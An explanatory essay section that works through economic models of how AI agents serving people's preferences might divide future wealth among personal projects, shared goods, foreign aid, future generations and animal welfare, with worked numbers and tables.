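In the model, people can buy three things. Basics, such as food and shelter, matter a lot at first but less with each further dollar. Personal projects matter only to the person who pays for them (Forethought's example is simulations of oneself), and she never tires of them. The shared good is something that everybody values a little, such as new civilisations full of flourishing people. Each person's welfare is

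√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g,

where x is what she spends on basics, y is what she spends on her projects, and g is what everyone together spends on the shared good. A dollar for her own projects is worth 5 billion times as much to her as a dollar for the shared good.

The world has $100 trillion to spend. Forethought works out how people divide it by comparing what one more dollar is worth in each use. For basics, that dollar is worth 1/(2√x).

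If one ruler owns everything, she buys basics until another dollar spent on them is worth 0.025 to her, the same as a dollar spent on her projects. That happens when √x is 20, so she spends $400 on basics and the rest on her projects.

If 10 billion people have $10,000 each and act separately, each makes the same comparison and spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on projects.

If the same people can make a binding agreement, each dollar that one person contributes comes with a dollar from everybody else. The resulting $10 billion is worth

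10,000,000,000 × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05

to her, twice as much as a dollar for her projects, so she gives up the projects entirely. She also stops buying basics sooner, when another dollar of them is worth 0.05. That leaves $100 for basics and $9,900 for the shared good.

| Who decides | Basics | Personal projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
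| 10 billion people, together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The agreement makes everyone better off by their own standards. Each person's welfare is 260 when they act separately (20 from basics and 240 from projects) and 505 when they act together (10 from basics and 495 from the shared good).

The model is very sensitive to the number of people. With 4.9 billion, the shared good would get nothing, and with 5.1 billion it would get nearly everything. This switch comes from the assumption that projects and the shared good never become less valuable as people buy more of them. Forethought finds this plausible for extremely rich people, who will already have satisfied their other wants, but is very unsure what people will prefer by then.

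AI agents might not reach such an agreement for the people they represent. They could make contracts much easier to negotiate and enforce, but each person would still do best if everyone else paid and they didn't. Forethought examines a contract under which each signatory pays $1, but only if at least 90 percent of people sign. In a group of 1,000 who value the shared good 1 percent as much as their own projects, a successful contract brings each person the equivalent of $9. If everyone is equally likely to sign, and signing is neither better nor worse for them than refusing, the contract succeeds only about a third of the time.

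The problem can be much worse in a large population. Suppose 100 million people value the shared good 0.001 percent as much as their projects. Success would bring each of them the equivalent of $900 for $1, but the chance of success is only 0.001 percent. An agent that faithfully served one of these people might well advise her not to sign. Forethought therefore prefers to spread power widely and keep a government that can tax people to fund the goods they vote for.

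### If people give a fixed share

Forethought also describes a kind of preference for which none of this works. Many people seem to set aside a fixed share of their money for good causes, however much good it does. They very rarely give a much larger share after learning that some charities achieve far more per dollar than they had believed.

Suppose a woman's welfare is

0.98 × log(spending on herself) + 0.02 × log(good done by her gifts).

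She gives away 2 percent of her income. An agreement that makes each dollar do 10 billion times as much good adds a constant to her welfare but doesn't change the best way to divide her money. She still gives 2 percent, whether power is concentrated or widely spread.

Forethought suggests that such a person may act as if a selfish part and a moral part of her had struck a bargain. If both parts value money in the same way, each gets a fixed share. If each extra dollar matters less to the selfish part but just as much to the moral part, the moral part's share grows as she gets richer. In both cases she cares about how much she herself gives, whereas in the main model she cares about the total given.

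Real people probably fall between the two models. Fixed shares fit the donation records fairly well, but they don't explain why Californians voted for cage-free eggs when so few bought them. Some people evidently support more spending on a moral aim when everyone has to pay.

### A country ten times as rich

The calculation below is an illustration, and its assumptions are too simple for a forecast. In 2025, the national income of the United States was about $32 trillion. The government gave $29.0 billion in foreign aid, which the German broadcaster DW reports was the smallest share of the economy among the 34 members of the OECD's aid committee. Private donors gave another $33.0 billion to international affairs, bringing the total to $62 billion, or 0.19 percent of national income.

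Now suppose AI raises American income tenfold, to $320 trillion, while prices and incomes in poor countries stay the same. The table compares three rules:

- **Fixed shares.** Aid and private gifts both grow tenfold.
- **A rising share.** Giving grows by 1.3 percent for every 1 percent of income growth, which doubles the share. The figure of 1.3 is arbitrary.
- **Coordinated funding.** A binding treaty holds official aid at the 0.7 percent target, and private gifts keep their present share.

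The last column compares each total with $318 billion a year. According to *What a Moonshot to End Extreme Poverty Would Cost* (Levitt, 2026), cash transfers on that scale would reduce extreme poverty to 1 percent of the world's population.

| | Share of national income | Yearly total for foreigners | Total ÷ $318 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.19% | $62 billion | 0.2 |
| Fixed shares | 0.19% | $620 billion | 1.9 |
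| Rising share | 0.39% | $1.24 trillion | 3.9 |
| Coordinated funding | 0.80% | $2.57 trillion | 8.1 |

Income growth matters more than the choice of rule. Even if the share halved, foreigners would receive $310 billion, five times as much as now. But under every rule the country would keep more than 99 percent of its income.

Giving a fixed share would also make donors appear to care less as they got richer, even though they gave more. On the logarithmic curve, someone ten times as rich would give recipients ten times as much money but appear to care only a tenth as much.

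The coordinated total depends on voters wanting to give more than they do now. Voters who prefer fixed shares have no reason to sign the treaty. But if voters resemble the people in Forethought's main model and enough of them take part, 0.7 percent is far too low.

### Foreigners

The money foreigners receive grows in proportion to the share, but their welfare grows more slowly. About 700 million people live on less than $2.15 a day, or $785 a year. Divided equally among them, the fixed-share total would give each person $886, more than doubling their income. The coordinated total would give each person about $3,670, roughly four times as much, but on the logarithmic curve it would do only about 2.3 times as much good.

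Both figures assume that the money reaches the poorest people, which is difficult to ensure even with good data. In the 23 countries that *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* examined, a realistic programme would cost 5.5 times as much as one based on everybody's exact needs, because its administrators can't observe people's incomes directly. Much of the aid would also go elsewhere if governments continued to use it to support allies.

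Agreements to fund shared goods could leave foreigners out entirely. Forethought imagines a nationalist who values a dollar spent on her own nation 100 times as much as a dollar spent on something the whole world values, in a world of 10 billion people where a billion belong to her nation and share her views. A global agreement would raise ten times as much money as a national one, but she values each dollar a hundredth as much, so she prefers the national agreement.

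She would choose the global agreement if she valued the world's good at more than a tenth of her nation's. Players in laboratory games easily meet that condition, since they give foreigners almost as much as compatriots. The weights implied by aid budgets are often far lower. So the choice depends largely on whether people making such an agreement would behave as they do with a few dollars in a game or as their governments do with an aid budget.

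Rich countries also affect foreigners in ways other than gifts. If automation there cost poor countries $1 trillion a year in lost exports, the $620 billion in the illustration would not make up for it. But unlike animals and people not yet born, foreigners can direct their own AI systems. A garment worker's agent would look for another job for her, even if she had little money to spend on it.

### People not yet born

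Nobody records how much Americans give to strangers who don't exist yet, so there is no share to multiply by ten. Many people save for their heirs, but that may not help anyone else.

Suppose everyone has two children. In about a century, a woman alive today will have 16 living great-great-grandchildren. If she cares only about her own descendants, her AI might manage a trust for those 16 people and do nothing for the billions of other people alive then.

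Families could do far more by acting together. Nearly everyone alive in 2126 will descend from people alive now, so concern for heirs could cover almost the whole population. But the families with the most money would have the most influence. If their descendants were likely to live in London, they would pay for a sea wall there before one in Dhaka.

Some kinds of protection are hard to limit to one's own family. An AI that prevents a pandemic to protect its principal's grandchildren also protects everyone else's. Future strangers would therefore benefit more from measures against disasters that threaten everyone than from measures that help only particular places or people.

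Rapid growth also gives even an impartial AI a reason to spend less on the future. If income rises tenfold in 30 years, it grows by about 8 percent a year. With no pure time preference and an inequality aversion of 1, the Ramsey rule sets the discount rate equal to that growth rate, so a dollar in 30 years counts a tenth as much as a dollar now. This argument doesn't apply to people who don't share in the growth, or to disasters that would make everyone poor.

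Barnett notes that people have children because they want a family, and rarely to add more happy people to the world. He expects people to settle other planets for a return on their investment. An AI serving such people would create large new populations only if someone already alive stood to benefit, or if people agreed to fund them as a shared good.

### Animals

American households spent an average of $1,579 on meat, poultry, fish and eggs to eat at home in 2025, or about $218 billion in total. That is almost nine times what Americans gave to environmental and animal charities. AI's effect on food spending may therefore matter more to animals than its effect on donations.

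Higher incomes could help hens. On the logarithmic curve, a shopper whose income rises tenfold loses only a tenth as much welfare with each dollar she spends. If her weight on hens stays the same, she will pay ten times as much to help them. If she would now pay $5 to give a hen a better year, she would then pay $50, which is more than cage-free eggs usually cost her. But donors' weights seem to change as they get richer, and shoppers' may too.

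Prices could help or harm animals. A shopper chooses a substitute for meat if

extra cost of the substitute + value of any lost taste < value to her of the animals spared.

If a woman values sparing a chicken at $1 and one bird provides four meals, sparing it is worth 25 cents a meal to her. The example assumes she can't taste the difference, and the prices in the table are invented.

| What AI does | Chicken, per meal | Substitute, per meal | What she buys |
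|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.50 | $3.50 | Chicken |
| Makes both cheaper by the same amount | $1.50 | $2.50 | Chicken, perhaps more often |
| Mostly makes chicken cheaper | $1.00 | $3.00 | Chicken, perhaps more often |
| Mostly makes the substitute cheaper | $2.00 | $2.20 | The substitute |

Her concern for chickens is the same in every row. Because it is weak, the price difference decides what she buys, and even someone who cared nothing for chickens would switch if the substitute became cheaper. Barnett accepts that preventing suffering may one day require little sacrifice from people, but he warns against assuming that it will.

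Making meat cheaper could also harm the animals. A poultry company's AI might help birds by detecting illness earlier, or harm them by finding ways to keep more of them in each shed. It would choose whichever method was most profitable unless customers or regulators objected.

Helping poor people could also increase the number of farmed animals, because people usually eat more meat as they escape poverty. Suppose the 700 million people in extreme poverty each ate 10 kilograms more chicken a year, and one bird yields 2 kilograms. Farmers would slaughter another 3.5 billion chickens a year, adding about 4 percent to the number of land animals killed for food. This doesn't justify keeping people poor, but an AI that pursued only its principals' concern for foreigners would have no reason to also look for cheap meat substitutes.

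Coordination helps animals only if enough people want to help them. Forethought warns that people might pool their money to create societies of happy humans, even if other kinds of minds could flourish more for the same cost. People might also agree to leave large parts of space as nature reserves, which Forethought counts as having no value. Reserves where wild animals suffered could be worse than empty space.

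### What changes with the kind of preference

The table gives the most likely results if an AI followed each kind of preference. It leaves out any protection that developers or governments might add.

| Group | Revealed preferences | Stated preferences | Reflective preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreigners | Transfers grow roughly in line with income, and nearly all the new wealth stays at home | Much larger transfers, provided the money arrives and other rich countries pay too | Probably more than now, as people correct false beliefs about aid, but with some favouritism towards compatriots |
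| People not yet born | Savings for heirs, and protection from disasters that also threaten the living | Anything from equal treatment to a heavy discount, depending on the question | Unclear, because false beliefs explain only part of the discounting |
| Animals | Mostly whatever is cheapest, with better conditions where they cost little | Bans on cages but seldom on slaughter, and priority for humans in emergencies | Probably better treatment, as people face facts about farming that they now avoid, but not equality with humans |

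The last column is the least certain. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* notes that people with very different worldviews agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, and that many of their disputes are really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. But the paper argues that this agreement supports only very limited kinds of moral convergence. People who agree that health is good can still disagree about how much the health of a foreigner or a hen matters.
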